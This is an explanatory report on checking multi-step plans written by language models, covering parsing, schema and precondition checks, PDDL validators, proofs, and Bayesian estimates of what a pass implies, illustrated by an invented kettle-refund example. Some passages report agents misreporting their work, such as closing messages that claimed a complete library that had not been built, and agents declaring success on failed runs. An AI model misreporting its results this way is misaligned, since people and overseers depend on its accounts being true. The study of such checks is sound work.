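# Executability and tool-consistency checks as proxies for correct plans written by language models

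## What is a multi-step plan, and what can be checked without knowing the right answer?

A multi-step plan is a sequence of steps meant to fulfil a request. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write such plans for work ranging from customer service to household robotics. The model that writes a plan is the planner, and the software or model that carries it out is the executor; one model can do both. A plan may be a list of actions, a set of calls to other software, or a short program that passes the result of one step to the next.

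Other software can check a plan before it takes effect. It can test whether the program runs, whether each call has the right form, and whether each step fits the situation in which it would happen. None of these checks requires knowing the right answer to the request, so developers can run them on any number of plans with very little effort. They often treat a pass as a sign that the plan is correct, which makes the pass a proxy, an easy measurement that stands in for a hard one. How good a proxy it is depends on exactly what a pass establishes, and explaining that requires a few definitions.

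### Tools, states and an invented example

A tool is a function outside the model that a plan can call, such as a database query or a robot action. Its function signature, or schema, gives its name and the names and types of its arguments and return values. The signature doesn't specify when a call makes sense, so a tool's description also needs preconditions, which must hold before the call, and effects, which are the changes the call makes. *TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a method for splitting long tasks into parts that the available tools can perform, combines each tool's input schema, output schema, preconditions and effects into a single "contract."

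Preconditions and effects refer to an environment state, a structured record of objects and their current properties. *ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022), which has language models write household-robot plans as Python programs, defines a state as a specific assignment of all object properties. The action `open(microwave)` changes the state from one in which the microwave is closed to one in which it is open.

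The following shop and its order are an invented example, to which later sections return. A customer writes: "refund the cheaper of the two kettles in order 118". The planner has two tools. The first, `get_items(order_id)`, returns the items in an order with their prices and changes nothing. The second, `refund(item_id, amount)`, pays the amount back to the customer and marks the item as refunded. Its preconditions are that the item has reached the customer and that the shop has not refunded it already. The state holds these records:

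| Item | Price | Delivered | Refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 (kettle) | 30 pounds | yes | no |
| k2 (kettle) | 45 pounds | yes | no |

The planner writes this program:

```
items = get_items(118)
chosen = max(items, key=lambda item: item.price)
refund(chosen.item_id, chosen.price)
```

The first line fetches both kettles, the second picks the one with the highest price, and the third refunds it. The program runs to the end without an error. Both calls fit their signatures, since 118 is an order number, k2 is an item and 45 is an amount. The customer has k2 and the shop has not refunded it, so the refund's preconditions are met. But the shop refunds the wrong kettle, because the planner wrote `max` where the request required `min`. A wrong plan that passes the checks, like this one, is a false pass.

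### Four properties of a plan

The weakest check on a plan written as code is that the code runs, meaning that it parses and finishes without an error. A plan can pass this check even if one of its steps fails. Suppose `refund` returns the word "refused" when a request is impossible, without raising an error. A program that refunds k2 twice and never checks the return values will then run to the end, even though the second refund is impossible.

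A plan is executable if the executor can carry out each step in the state left by the earlier steps. The double refund fails this condition. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) gives the definition in the standard form used in automated planning. A planning task is a tuple ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩, where S is the set of states, A the set of actions with their arguments filled in, s₀ the starting state and G the set of goal states. The transition function γ maps a state and an action to the next state. If an action's preconditions fail in a state, γ is undefined for that pair and the action is not applicable. A plan ⟨a₁, …, a_T⟩ is executable if each action a_t is applicable in the state s_{t−1}, where s_t = γ(s_{t−1}, a_t).

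In the kettle example, a₁ is `get_items(118)`, which doesn't change the state, so s₁ = s₀. Then a₂ is `refund(k2, 45)`, which is applicable in s₁ and leads to s₂, which differs from s₁ only in that k2 is marked as refunded. The plan is therefore executable.

A checker can check part of this without tracking preconditions. A plan is tool-consistent if it calls only available tools, fits their signatures and refers only to things that exist in the state or that earlier steps produced. The double refund is tool-consistent because k2 exists and 45 is an amount in both calls, even though the plan is not executable.

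Validity also requires the final state s_T to lie in G. To check this, someone must first write G down, usually in a formal notation such as PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which describes actions, starting states and goals. The checker in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) runs three tests, from weakest to strongest: whether the actions parse, whether each action's preconditions hold in the current state, and whether the goal holds at the end. With the goal "k1 refunded, k2 not refunded", the kettle plan passes the first two tests and fails the third.

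A correct plan does what the person asked for, whether or not anybody wrote the goal down formally. A valid plan can still be incorrect, because it only has to reach the written goal, which can leave things out. The goal above does not mention money, so a plan that calls `refund(k1, 1)` satisfies it by marking the right kettle as refunded, even though the customer receives only one pound.

| What the plan does | Code runs | Executable | Valid | Correct |
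|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a misspelt field, `pirce`, and crashes | no | no | no | no |
| Refunds k2 twice and ignores the second answer | yes | no | no | no |
| Refunds the dearer kettle, k2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Refunds k1, but for 1 pound | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Refunds k1 for 30 pounds | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The first three properties are strictly ordered, but the ordering is looser at the top. *PlanGenLLMs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of planning with language models, calls executability and correctness "orthogonal". An executable plan may miss the goal, and a correct plan may consist of high-level steps that the executor cannot perform as written. For example, a shop assistant could follow the plan "Find the cheaper kettle and give the money back", but a program that accepts only the two calls could not. Some plans that would have fulfilled the request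 also fail a check, and these are false rejections.

### What papers mean by "executability"

Papers use "executability" for different combinations of the first two properties, and occasionally for more than those two. Singh and colleagues measure the fraction of a plan's actions that the environment can carry out, even if the actions have nothing to do with the task. Their best configuration scored 0.90, but only 40% of its runs achieved everything the task required. Scoring individual actions also tends to give higher numbers than counting the plans that are executable from beginning to end. If each step of a ten-step plan had an independent 90% chance of being possible, only about 35% of such plans would be fully executable (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

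*Parsel* (2022), which presents a system that turns outlined steps into code, checks the plan as a whole. A plan passes if its syntax is correct and it executes successfully in VirtualHome, the simulated household that Singh and colleagues also used. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies agents (models that act through tools) and sets four conditions for each call: the tool must be available, the arguments must fit its schema, the explicit preconditions must hold, and any values from earlier steps must be present and of the right type. Under this definition, tool consistency is part of executability, as it is in this report.

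Other papers draw these boundaries differently. When a planner outputs a complete plan, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues class a step that names a non-existent object as malformed output, along with text that does not parse, and keep "precondition violation" for well-formed steps in the wrong state. Wei and colleagues use a broader category that includes constraints from the request, such as leaving out sugar when the cake is for a diabetic, so it already covers part of correctness.

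Some of the best-known figures in the field concern validity. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, report that models succeeded in generating "executable plans" about 3% of the time. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) claims in a section heading that language models cannot generate executable plans, citing as evidence that about 12% of GPT-4's plans were "executable without errors and goal-reaching". Both results describe old models. The 12% figure counts whole plans that reach a goal, while the 0.90 figure counts single actions that may not lead to one, so the two can't be compared directly.

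### Why cheap checks stand in for correctness

Mao and colleagues state the planner's problem in a way that shows what the substitution leaves out:

maximise Pr[Done(x, s_L)] subject to Align(H, T)

Here x is the request, s_L the final state, H the plan (a tree of subtasks) and T the library of tools. Done holds if the final state fulfils the request. Align holds if every lowest-level subtask has a tool and every call meets its preconditions. Only Done depends on x, so a word in the request, such as "cheaper", cannot affect the result of testing Align. A developer who screens plans for executability tests Align in the hope that Done also holds.

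Developers accept this because Done is usually unavailable. Someone writes the preconditions of `refund` once, and they apply to every order. The goal "k1 refunded, k2 not refunded" applies to only one request, and whoever writes it must first find out which kettle is cheaper, which is most of the task. Benchmark designers avoid this problem by starting with the formal goal. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, for example, had a language model write natural-language task descriptions from PDDL files. In real use, the request comes first. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) observe in *OSReward*, a study of how well models judge agents that operate computers, that hand-written verifiers cover only a handful of curated tasks and that many real tasks have no checkable outcome.

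A stored reference plan is of limited help because several plans can be right. The kettle program could take the minimum price, or sort the items and take the first, but a comparison with one stored text would reject the other. Rezaeian and colleagues judge feasibility rather than agreement with a reference because many tool tasks allow more than one order of calls. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, which separated executability from correctness early on, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) compared programs that people had written for the same household task. Even the closest pair had less than half of the longer program in common.

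The remaining option is to have people read the plans or watch the runs, which works but is slow. Sun and colleagues spent roughly 800 human hours getting trustworthy verdicts on 1,019 recorded runs, or about 47 minutes for each run in the final set. Three annotators labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. *MAADBench* (2026) reports comparable figures for two older collections of agent records, where annotators had to analyse what went wrong. One took approximately 115 person-minutes per record, and the other took 84.3 person-hours for 184 records, or about 27 minutes each.

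Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured a median of 2.55 milliseconds per command for an automatic checker that tests whether a shell command is well formed, names an installed program and uses options which that program accepts. At that rate, checking a hundred commands would take about a quarter of a second. The comparison with the annotators favours the checker, because the annotators were answering a harder question. Althoubi notes that the checker has only the command and the local environment, so it cannot determine what the command was meant to achieve or whether that was the right thing to do.

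A second language model could judge the plan, as many projects now have one do. Wei and colleagues report that such judges are known to be sensitive to the position and length of answers and to the wording of the prompt, and that the same judge can give contradictory verdicts. Sun and colleagues tested 27 judges and found that they shared a tendency to be too lenient on runs where the agent declares success but has failed. On a subset of hard cases, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time. The judges accurate enough to trust were too expensive to use for the millions of verdicts that training and evaluation require.

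Another way to check a plan is to carry it out and see what happens. This is often sensible for a plan that only reads data, but running a plan that changes something may expose mistakes too late to undo them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which is the information it has gathered, from the state of the world. Software can always roll back the context by deleting text, but it can only partly roll back the world, and some actions have no compensating action or only a prohibitively expensive one.

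In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, into five classes by how hard it is to undo a successful call. The lowest class, which covers read-only calls, contained 62.1% of the tools. The highest, which includes any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders, contained 21.5%, more than half of the tools outside the lowest class. These labels are drafts. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI suggestions, only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft labels, and most of the others were higher, so the true share of hard-to-undo tools may well be larger.

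Waghmare and Sufi also warn that the existence of a refund or delete operation does not show that an action's consequences are bounded. In the kettle example, the shop can ask for its 45 pounds back, but by then the customer has seen the payment and may have spent it. Rezaeian and colleagues point out that in workflows with external transactions, how deep in the workflow the first invalid action occurs can determine both how much damage the failure does and whether recovery is feasible. A check that runs before the first call is appealing in such settings, even if it can detect only steps that were never possible.

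## How are the checks carried out?

Checkers usually start with the test that needs the least computation, so a plan with a missing bracket is rejected before any test that needs a simulated environment. In the full sequence, a checker parses the text, compares each call with the list of tools, traces the references between steps, tests preconditions in a simulated state, and runs the plan in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment. Each system described below implements only some of these tests.

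### Parsing

A parser uses a grammar to turn the planner's text into a structure that other software can inspect. For a Python program, that structure is an abstract syntax tree, which records every assignment and every call with its arguments. Building the tree does not run the code. The kettle program parses into three statements. If the planner had left the closing bracket off the last line, the parser would have returned an error with the position of the fault.

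Planners can also write plans as JSON, a text format for structured data, with one entry per step. In *m&m's*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared JSON with Python on requests that take one to three tools, such as identifying a garment in a picture and then looking it up on Wikipedia. Every model produced more plans that ran without errors in JSON than in Python. A common fault in the Python plans was failing to access the output of an earlier tool. A program with this fault can still parse, so finding it requires one of the later layers of checks.

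### Tool names and arguments

The next check needs the parsed plan and the tool list. For every call, the checker looks up the tool's name and confirms that the call supplies every required argument, supplies none that the schema lacks, and gives each one a value of the right type. In the kettle program, `get_items` and `refund` are both on the list, and 118 is a whole number, as an order number should be. The program doesn't state the type of `chosen.price`, so the checker has to infer it from the output schema of `get_items`, which specifies a numeric price for every item. Without an output schema, the checker can do little more than count the arguments of `refund`. It would still reject `refund(chosen.item_id)`, because the tool also requires an amount.

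Ma and colleagues built a rule-based verifier that tests whether each tool is on a list of 33, whether its argument names match those in a metadata file, and whether it accepts the type of output that the previous tool returns. Image classification followed by a Wikipedia search passes, because the classifier returns a text label and the search takes text. An image-captioning tool would also pass in the classifier's place, because it too takes a picture and returns text, even if a whole caption makes a poor search term. The verifier does not compare argument values with the request.

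The verifier's advantage over running the plan is that it shows where the error is. The executor only passes on the tool's own error message, which Ma and colleagues found could be vague enough to lead models to make the wrong fixes.

### References between steps

Steps also depend on each other. One can draw a plan as a directed graph, with a node for each step and an arrow from each step to every step that uses its result. In the kettle program, the graph is a simple chain, because line 1 produces `items`, line 2 uses `items` to produce `chosen`, and line 3 uses `chosen`. The graph must have no cycles, since two steps that each wait for the other's result can never start. If the executor runs the steps in their written order, the plan must also have no forward references, meaning that no step may use the result of a later one. If the planner swapped the last two lines of the kettle program,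 each line would still parse and each call would still have the arguments it needs, but `refund` would use `chosen` one line before the program defines it.

*SPIN* (Ozaki and Patel, 2026) builds a validator around this graph for planners that answer questions about industrial equipment. The planner writes four labelled lines for each step: the task in plain words, the agent that should do it, the earlier steps it depends on, and the expected output. The validator extracts these lines by pattern matching. It checks that all four kinds are present in equal numbers, that the steps run from 1 to N without gaps, that every agent is on an approved list, and that each step depends only on lower-numbered steps. The last rule excludes cycles because every arrow in the graph must lead from a lower-numbered step to a higher-numbered one.

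The validator collects every violation before it returns. For example, if step 2 of a two-step plan depends on step 3, the planner receives two errors, one because step 3 is out of range and one because it is a forward reference.

Each model wrote 141 plans. Before any repair, 138 of Mistral Medium's passed, compared with 3 from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Across all the models, the most frequent errors were unequal numbers of the four lines, unknown agent names and gaps in the numbering. A planner can make all of these mistakes even with a sound idea of how to do the task, so a low pass rate may reflect trouble with the format more than poor planning.

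Ozaki and Patel call this property executability, but their definition is much narrower than the one given earlier. They note that passing the check does not mean a plan succeeds at the task. The validator ignores the content of the task descriptions and has no access to the tools' arguments. In one of their examples, a user asks whether to recommend a new work order for a chiller or whether it is too early to decide. The plan retrieves the old work orders, looks for anomalies, analyses both, and creates a new work order if the analysis favours one. Its numbering and dependencies are valid, but it could create a work order when the user asked only for advice.

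Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriPhy*, combine the graph test with a type check. Their plans list measurements to make on an AI-generated video, in order to decide whether it is physically plausible and shows what the prompt described. The planner splits the prompt into claims, each with an exact quotation, and writes the whole plan before any software examines the video. A compiler turns the plan into a graph G, which must satisfy this condition before anything runs:

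Valid(G) = Parse(G) ∧ Refs(G) ∧ Typed(G) ∧ Acyclic(G) ∧ [every claim has at least one check]

The symbol ∧ means "and". Refs requires every identifier to refer to something and every prerequisite of a step to be in the graph. Typed requires each operation to receive the right kinds of input. For instance, a test of whether one object is behind another must receive the objects' outlines and a depth measurement. Acyclic requires the graph to have no cycles. A common test repeatedly removes steps that have no prerequisites left until no more can be removed. If any steps remain, the graph has a cycle.

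Unlike most structural checks, the condition on claims refers back to the request. Under the same rule, a kettle planner would have to include at least one step for each part of the customer's message that it had listed. The rule would not catch the error if the planner failed to list the word "cheaper" or attached the wrong step to it.

If a line fails, the system keeps the claim and can call the planner again, passing on the error message from the parser or type checker but never a suggested answer. If the line still fails after a fixed number of attempts, the system sends the claim to a general-purpose model and records the substitution.

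### Preconditions in a simulated state

The checks so far work without any information about the shop. Testing preconditions takes two more inputs: the recorded state at the start, and a description of each tool's preconditions and effects. Together they form a model of the environment. The checker copies the state and steps through the plan on the copy:

```
state  = copy(starting_state)
values = {}                          # results of earlier steps

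for i, step in enumerate(plan, start=1):
    args = fill_in(step.arguments, values)
    for condition in preconditions(step.tool, args):
        if not holds(condition, state):
            return FAIL, i, condition
    values[i] = predict_output(step.tool, args, state)
    state = apply_effects(step.tool, args, state)

return PASS, state
```

Here `fill_in` replaces references such as `chosen.item_id` with values from earlier steps, and `predict_output` supplies those values without calling the real tool. For `get_items`, the checker can read them from the recorded state. On the kettle plan, the loop looks up both kettles, sets `chosen` to k2, and confirms that k2 has reached the customer and that the shop has not refunded it. It then changes k2's record in the copy to "refunded" and returns a pass.

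The plan that refunds k2 twice shows why the checker must update the state after every step. Both refunds are well formed, and both would pass if the checker compared them with the original records. In the updated copy, k2 is already marked as refunded when the loop reaches the second refund, so the loop returns a failure with the step number and the precondition that did not hold.

It stops there because γ is undefined for that state and action, so it has no later state to work with. Ozaki and Patel's validator can keep collecting errors because its rules don't depend on a state. Some systems have a language model apply this kind of checklist instead of running a loop, as Rezaeian and colleagues did for plans their agents had not yet started.

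### The PDDL validator VAL

VAL is a widely used validator that applies this procedure to plans for environments described in PDDL. In that notation, a simplified version of the refund tool, without the amount, looks like this:

```
(:action refund
  :parameters   (?i - item)
  :precondition (and (delivered ?i) (not (refunded ?i)))
  :effect       (refunded ?i))
```

VAL takes a plan, a domain file with such action definitions, and a problem file with the objects, starting state and goal. As *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) describes, VAL tries to execute the actions, testing each one's preconditions. If the plan is executable, VAL then compares the final state with the goal. It returns an error if either test fails. The kettle plan from the earlier example would fail only the goal test.

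An error from such a validator can be specific. *SCOPE* (2026), a planning method for open-ended environments, uses the validator's output to identify the position of the failing action, the conditions that did not hold, and the goals that the plan left unmet.

VAL depends on an agreed meaning for PDDL. *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* (Howey and Long, 2003) explains that an automatic validator became possible because the 3rd International Planning Competition had settled on a semantics for its version of the language, including what counts as a valid plan. *PDDL2.1* (Long, 2003) extends the definition of an executable plan to actions that take time, by requiring each action's invariant conditions to hold throughout the action.

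Checking a plan this way usually takes far less computation than finding one. A plan of L steps takes L rounds of the loop to check, while a naive search may have to consider bᴸ sequences if b actions are possible in each state. With four possible actions per state and ten steps, checking takes ten rounds, while the search may have to consider about a million sequences (4¹⁰). *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* (2013) exploited this difference by using a PDDL validator to score candidate plans while randomly sampling possible ones.

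A validator is software and can contain mistakes. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) warned that speed optimisations in VAL's code sometimes obscure its relation to the definition of PDDL, so VAL might apply different rules from the intended ones. An alternative, INVAL, follows the definition more closely but ran substantially slower in their experiments. They compared both with a validator in Isabelle/HOL, a system for machine-checked proofs. Its definition of a valid plan is less than a quarter as long as VAL's.

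### A trial run

A sandbox replaces the written description of the tools with working copies of them. The executor runs the plan there, and the checker looks for errors. This can expose faults that no schema or precondition covers. Suppose the payment service rejects refunds to expired cards, but nobody listed that rule as a precondition. The loop above would accept a plan that refunds an expired card, but an accurate test copy of the service would return an error. A trial run also catches a misspelt field such as `item.pirce` when the checker has no output schema.

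The sandbox needs tools that work and inputs that exist. Ma and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, TaskBench, because its requests use placeholder file names such as "example.png" and its tools have no implementations, so nobody can run the plans. The tools must also not be able to change anything outside the sandbox. For one of their benchmarks, Rezaeian and colleagues replay an agent's calls on a copy of the state. *SCOPE* first uses a validator to find logical inconsistencies, then a simulator to see how the environment responds.

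The table shows the results for the original kettle plan and the three broken variants at each of the five layers. A dash means the checker has already rejected the plan.

| Plan | Parsing | Names and arguments | References | Preconditions | Trial run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, refunds k2 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| `refund` without an amount | pass | fail | – | – | – |
| Last two lines swapped | pass | pass | fail | – | – |
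| `refund` line repeated | pass | pass | pass | fail | – |

The earlier layers are still needed when a plan gets a trial run. If `refund` reports a refusal without raising an error, as in the earlier example, only the precondition test catches the repeated line. The original plan passes all five layers because none of them uses the customer's message. Comparing the end state with the customer's request could catch that plan's mistake.

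### Who writes the environment model, and what if it is wrong?

Parsing requires only a grammar. The checks on calls and references require only the plan and the tool list, though the full type check also requires output schemas. Developers write input schemas anyway, because a planner needs them to call the tools. Calling a tool doesn't require formal preconditions and effects, so someone has to write them for the checker and keep the recorded state consistent with the real one.

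Benchmark designers usually supply the model that plans are checked against. In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, Huang and Zhang (2024) ran VAL with the PDDL files that came with standard planning problems. They also had language models write such files from English descriptions. GPT-4o, now an old model, wrote files for 100 problems about stacking blocks. A solver could produce plans from these files for 64 of the problems, and 60 of those plans were correct when checked against the benchmark's own files. The other four were valid under GPT-4o's files but not the benchmark's.

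More natural descriptions made the task harder, partly because they leave out what any reader would infer. The models often omitted "clear", the property that a block has nothing on top of it. People who write specifications have a similar problem. *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* notes that a PDDL specification for emergency response may misstate how many responders are available or leave out constraints that people take for granted.

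Impossible plans can pass the checks if the model omits a precondition, and workable plans can fail if it includes one that the real tool lacks. A missing effect can cause either problem. Without the effect that marks an item as refunded, the loop would pass the plan that refunds k2 twice. Huang and Zhang found models that failed to specify that lifting a block off a stack leaves the block beneath it clear. A checker using such a model would reject a later step that picks up the lower block, even though the step is possible.

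One way to test an action model is to replay plans that are known to work. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* replayed plans for 1,006 solved problems in seven domains on an independently rebuilt set of actions, and every plan worked. This test can reveal preconditions that are too strict but not ones that are missing, because leaving out a precondition never makes a working plan fail. Finding missing preconditions requires plans that are known to be impossible.

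A checker with a perfect description of the tools can still give wrong answers if its recorded state is out of date. If the checker reads order 118 at 9:00, a member of staff refunds k2 at 9:05, and the executor starts at 9:10, the plan will have passed even though its refund is no longer possible. *GAVEL* (2026), a method for planning long tasks, runs its version of the loop on a "believed" graph of the environment, so a plan passes if it fits that graph, whether or not the graph is accurate. Rezaeian and colleagues add that web pages and other environments that an agent sees only in part may require an estimate of the state. Checking in advance brought no consistent benefit in a set of airline and retail tasks, and they suggest, but did not test, that changes during the conversation made the plans out of date.

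A checker can reduce this risk by repeating the precondition test immediately before each call, using fresh records. In the example, it would find at ten past nine that the shop had already refunded k2. This requires reading the state again at every step, and the records can still change in the short interval between the test and the call.

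## What does a pass prove, and how far should it raise confidence?

As long as the environment model stays fixed, a failed check is more conclusive than a passed one. Every valid plan is executable, so one failed precondition proves that a plan is invalid. A pass shows only that the plan is executable, and an executable plan can still miss its goal, as the kettle plan does.

In the extreme case, an empty plan is executable in every state because it has no steps whose preconditions could fail. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues define planning tasks so that the starting state is never a goal state, which means the empty plan is never valid. When a request is impossible, every executable plan is wrong, and the right response is to say that nothing can be done. For example, if a customer asks for a refund on a kettle that never arrived, the planner can still write an executable plan that refunds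 a different item. The systems that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested recognised unsolvable tasks in under 10% of episodes.

*Scaling LLM Planning* (2025) tests executability and validity separately, using a conventional planner, a program that searches for plans. To test whether a model's plan is executable, it removes the original goals from the problem and requires only that the model's actions take place. To test validity, it restores the goals and still requires the actions. If the planner needs extra steps to reach the goals, the model's plan was not valid. For example, if the goal were "k1 refunded", the planner would have to add a refund of k1 to the kettle plan.

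A pass doesn't show that a plan is nearly right. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) found that invalid plans rarely advanced towards the goal, even when they obeyed all the rules of the environment.

### From a valid plan to a correct one

A validator such as VAL also checks whether the plan reaches the goal, so a pass is much stronger evidence that the plan is correct. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) notes that language models, unlike classical planners, don't guarantee valid plans, so it runs VAL on every plan and discards those that fail. Barring bugs in VAL, the remaining plans are all valid for the given PDDL files. They can still be incorrect for three reasons.

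The environment model may misdescribe the world, as it does if it omits the payment service's rule about expired cards.

The formal goal may misstate the request. Suppose a language model translates the customer's message into a goal but confuses the two prices, producing "k2 refunded, k1 not refunded". The validator will then accept a plan that refunds the more expensive kettle and reject the plan the customer wanted.

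The agent may misreport the result in its final reply. It could refund k1 for 30 pounds, as requested, and then tell the customer to expect 45. If the request is a question, the reply is all the person receives, so a false reply means the whole task has failed. *Building to the Test* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports closing messages that described a complete library when the agents had not built one. In 18 runs, no agent checked unprompted how much of the requested behaviour its tests covered.

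A pass would prove that a plan is correct, and that the person receives a true account of it, if all of these conditions held:

- The action descriptions match the real tools, with no precondition or effect missing.
- The recorded starting state is accurate, and nothing except the plan changes the relevant records before the last step.
- The written goal holds only in states that fulfil the request.
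- The checker applies the definition of a valid plan correctly, and the executor carries out exactly the plan that passed.
- The reply describes the final state truthfully.

A check of executability alone cannot meet these conditions because it has no written goal.

Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, show how much a formal guarantee can establish. They had a language model write generalised plans, which are programs that return a plan for any task of a given kind. In one kind of task, a man walks from a shed to a gate, picks up spanners on the way and tightens loose nuts. Each spanner can tighten only one nut. Earlier programs of this sort had solved every test task in 14 benchmark domains, but only analysis by hand could show that they would solve every other task in those domains.

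Stein and colleagues had the model write each program in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The model also had to prove that, for every starting state and goal that satisfy the domain's constraints, the program returns an executable plan whose final state satisfies the goal. Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, checks the proof. The method produced valid proofs for 12 of 13 domains.

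These proofs cover infinitely many tasks and greatly reduce the risk of a faulty checker. They still depend on a PDDL description and domain constraints that people supply. PDDL has no notation for which tasks can occur, so these constraints often exist only in the code that generates test problems. In the spanner domain, that code only produces tasks in which every nut starts loose, so a proof that relies on this doesn't apply to a task in which some nut starts tightened. Similarly, a proof about the kettle program would be only as good as the formula someone wrote for "cheaper".

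### Guarantees for tool calls, and their exceptions

A further difficulty with plans that call ordinary software tools is that nobody knows what a tool will return until it runs. Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, deal with this by planning over the names of values instead of the values. Their software compiles a tool catalogue into a PDDL model that records only whether a value is available for each named field, such as "latitude". A language model turns the request into one goal per requested result, and a search algorithm finds the shortest plan that reaches all the goals.

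In their example, a user asks for the weather in Paris and Nice next Monday, and in Nice on Tuesday. The search returns five actions: one city lookup, one date lookup and three forecasts. One city lookup is enough in the planning model because any city's latitude makes "latitude" available. The real task takes seven calls because Nice and Tuesday each need their own lookup. A language model proposes the extra calls during execution, and the software accepts a proposal only if the remaining plan stays valid.

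Shrestha and colleagues prove four properties of this system. Every call's preconditions hold in the recorded state when the system makes the call. Every argument comes from the user's messages, an earlier tool response or a default that the application's developers configured. Every result the system counts as complete corresponds to a successful call that a verifier accepted. If the search exhausts all reachable states without finding a plan, no sequence of calls that passes the system's checks can complete the request.

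They also list the limits of these guarantees, which hold only for the compiled model. The language model that reads the request can misread it, and an argument with a genuine source can still have the wrong value or belong to the wrong object. The verifier is also a language model and can err, and nothing constrains the final reply.

Most of this system would miss the kettle error. The identifier k2 has a genuine source, `get_items`, and the model records only that an item identifier is available, so it represents both kettles the same way. The verifier might detect the mistake, but it runs after the call, when the shop has already paid out the money.

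One of the paper's experiments compared plans that had passed the same validity test. It replaced the search with a language model that wrote the plan, then tested the plan and allowed one repair. On tasks where the language model never produced an invalid plan, the version with search still led by 9.8 percentage points (interval 5.1 to 14.4).

The test included the compiled goals, so these plans were valid in the model as well as executable. The gap between the two planners was largest on tasks where a tool works only in certain device states, such as sending a message, which requires mobile service to be on. Shrestha and colleagues attribute much of that gap to plans that passed validation but had extra or misordered steps that changed the state. They call the 9.8-point figure descriptive because the tasks without an invalid plan are not a random sample. The figure doesn't measure how often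 a passing plan is wrong, but it suggests that plans equally valid in a model can differ considerably in how well they work.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2025) are similarly explicit in *NormCode*, which describes their language for writing plans that people can audit: "compilation validates structure, not intent". Their compiler ensures that a plan parses, that each step has a unique number and a complete configuration, that all data have declared types, and that every file or prompt the plan mentions has a link. It does not ensure that the plan achieves its purpose, will run successfully, is logically sound or is efficient.

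Their list also shows that a pass means different things in different systems. The *NormCode* compiler accepts plans with circular dependencies between steps, and a different component detects the problem later. Ozaki and Patel's validator, described earlier, rejects such plans before they start. Guan and colleagues report perfect accuracy for a compiled plan that adds numbers of up to 150 digits, but they measured that accuracy by comparing its output with known sums, not by checking that it compiled.

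### The chance that a passing plan is correct

Developers can rarely confirm all the conditions for a proof, so in practice a pass is a piece of evidence. Its strength depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of correct plans among all the plans that a planner writes, t the share of correct plans that pass, and f the share of wrong plans that pass. Bayes' theorem then gives the chance that a passing plan is correct:

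P(correct | pass) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The numerator is the share of all plans that are correct and pass, and the denominator is the share that pass, whether correct or not. Suppose a planner writes 1,000 plans and 400 are correct (p = 0.4). If 95% of the correct plans pass (t = 0.95), that gives 380 passes. If half of the 600 wrong plans also pass (f = 0.5), that adds 300. Of the 680 passing plans, 380 are correct, so a pass raises confidence that a plan is correct from 40% to about 56%.

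With f = 0.95, 570 wrong plans pass, so 380 of the 950 passing plans are correct, or 40%. A pass then gives no information, because wrong plans pass as often as correct ones. The table shows results for other values of f, with p and t unchanged.

| Share of wrong plans that pass (f) | Plans that pass, of 1,000 | Chance that a passing plan is correct | Chance that a rejected plan is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
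| 0.05 | 410 | 93% | 3% |
| 0.20 | 500 | 76% | 4% |
| 0.50 | 680 | 56% | 6% |
| 0.80 | 860 | 44% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 950 | 40% | 40% |

At f = 0.5, a rejection is far more informative than a pass. A rejection lowers the chance that a plan is correct from 40% to 6%, while a pass raises it only to 56%. For a pass to justify 95% confidence, f would have to be about 0.03, which means the check would catch roughly 97% of wrong plans.

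The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that a plan is correct are p/(1 − p), and a pass multiplies them by t/f. In the example, the odds start at 2 to 3 and the multiplier is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The value of a pass therefore depends on how t compares with f, not on t alone. If a check often rejects unusual but correct plans, t can be lower than f, and a pass should then reduce confidence. For example, t = 0.8 and f = 0.9 would lower confidence from 40% to 37%.

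The multiplier applies to the odds that a plan was correct before the check, so a passing plan is more likely to be correct on an easy task than on a hard one. With t = 0.95 and f = 0.5, a passing plan is correct 88% of the time if the planner gets 80% of such tasks right, but only 17% of the time if it gets 10% right. A developer who measures the reliability of passing plans on easy tasks will be too confident about passing plans on hard ones.

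Screening can also reduce the number of requests that the system fulfils when the planner writes only one plan for each request. In the example, 400 of the 1,000 plans would have succeeded without the check, and only 380 succeed with it, but the check also stops 300 wrong plans. The check is worthwhile if a wrong refund costs more than asking a member of staff to handle the order.

Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that a software agent fixed 32.5% of a set of programming issues when it submitted its only attempt unchecked. When a language model first screened the attempts at a fixed threshold, the rate fell to 25.1%, because the screening rejected correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt.

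### Why the checks lose information as planners improve

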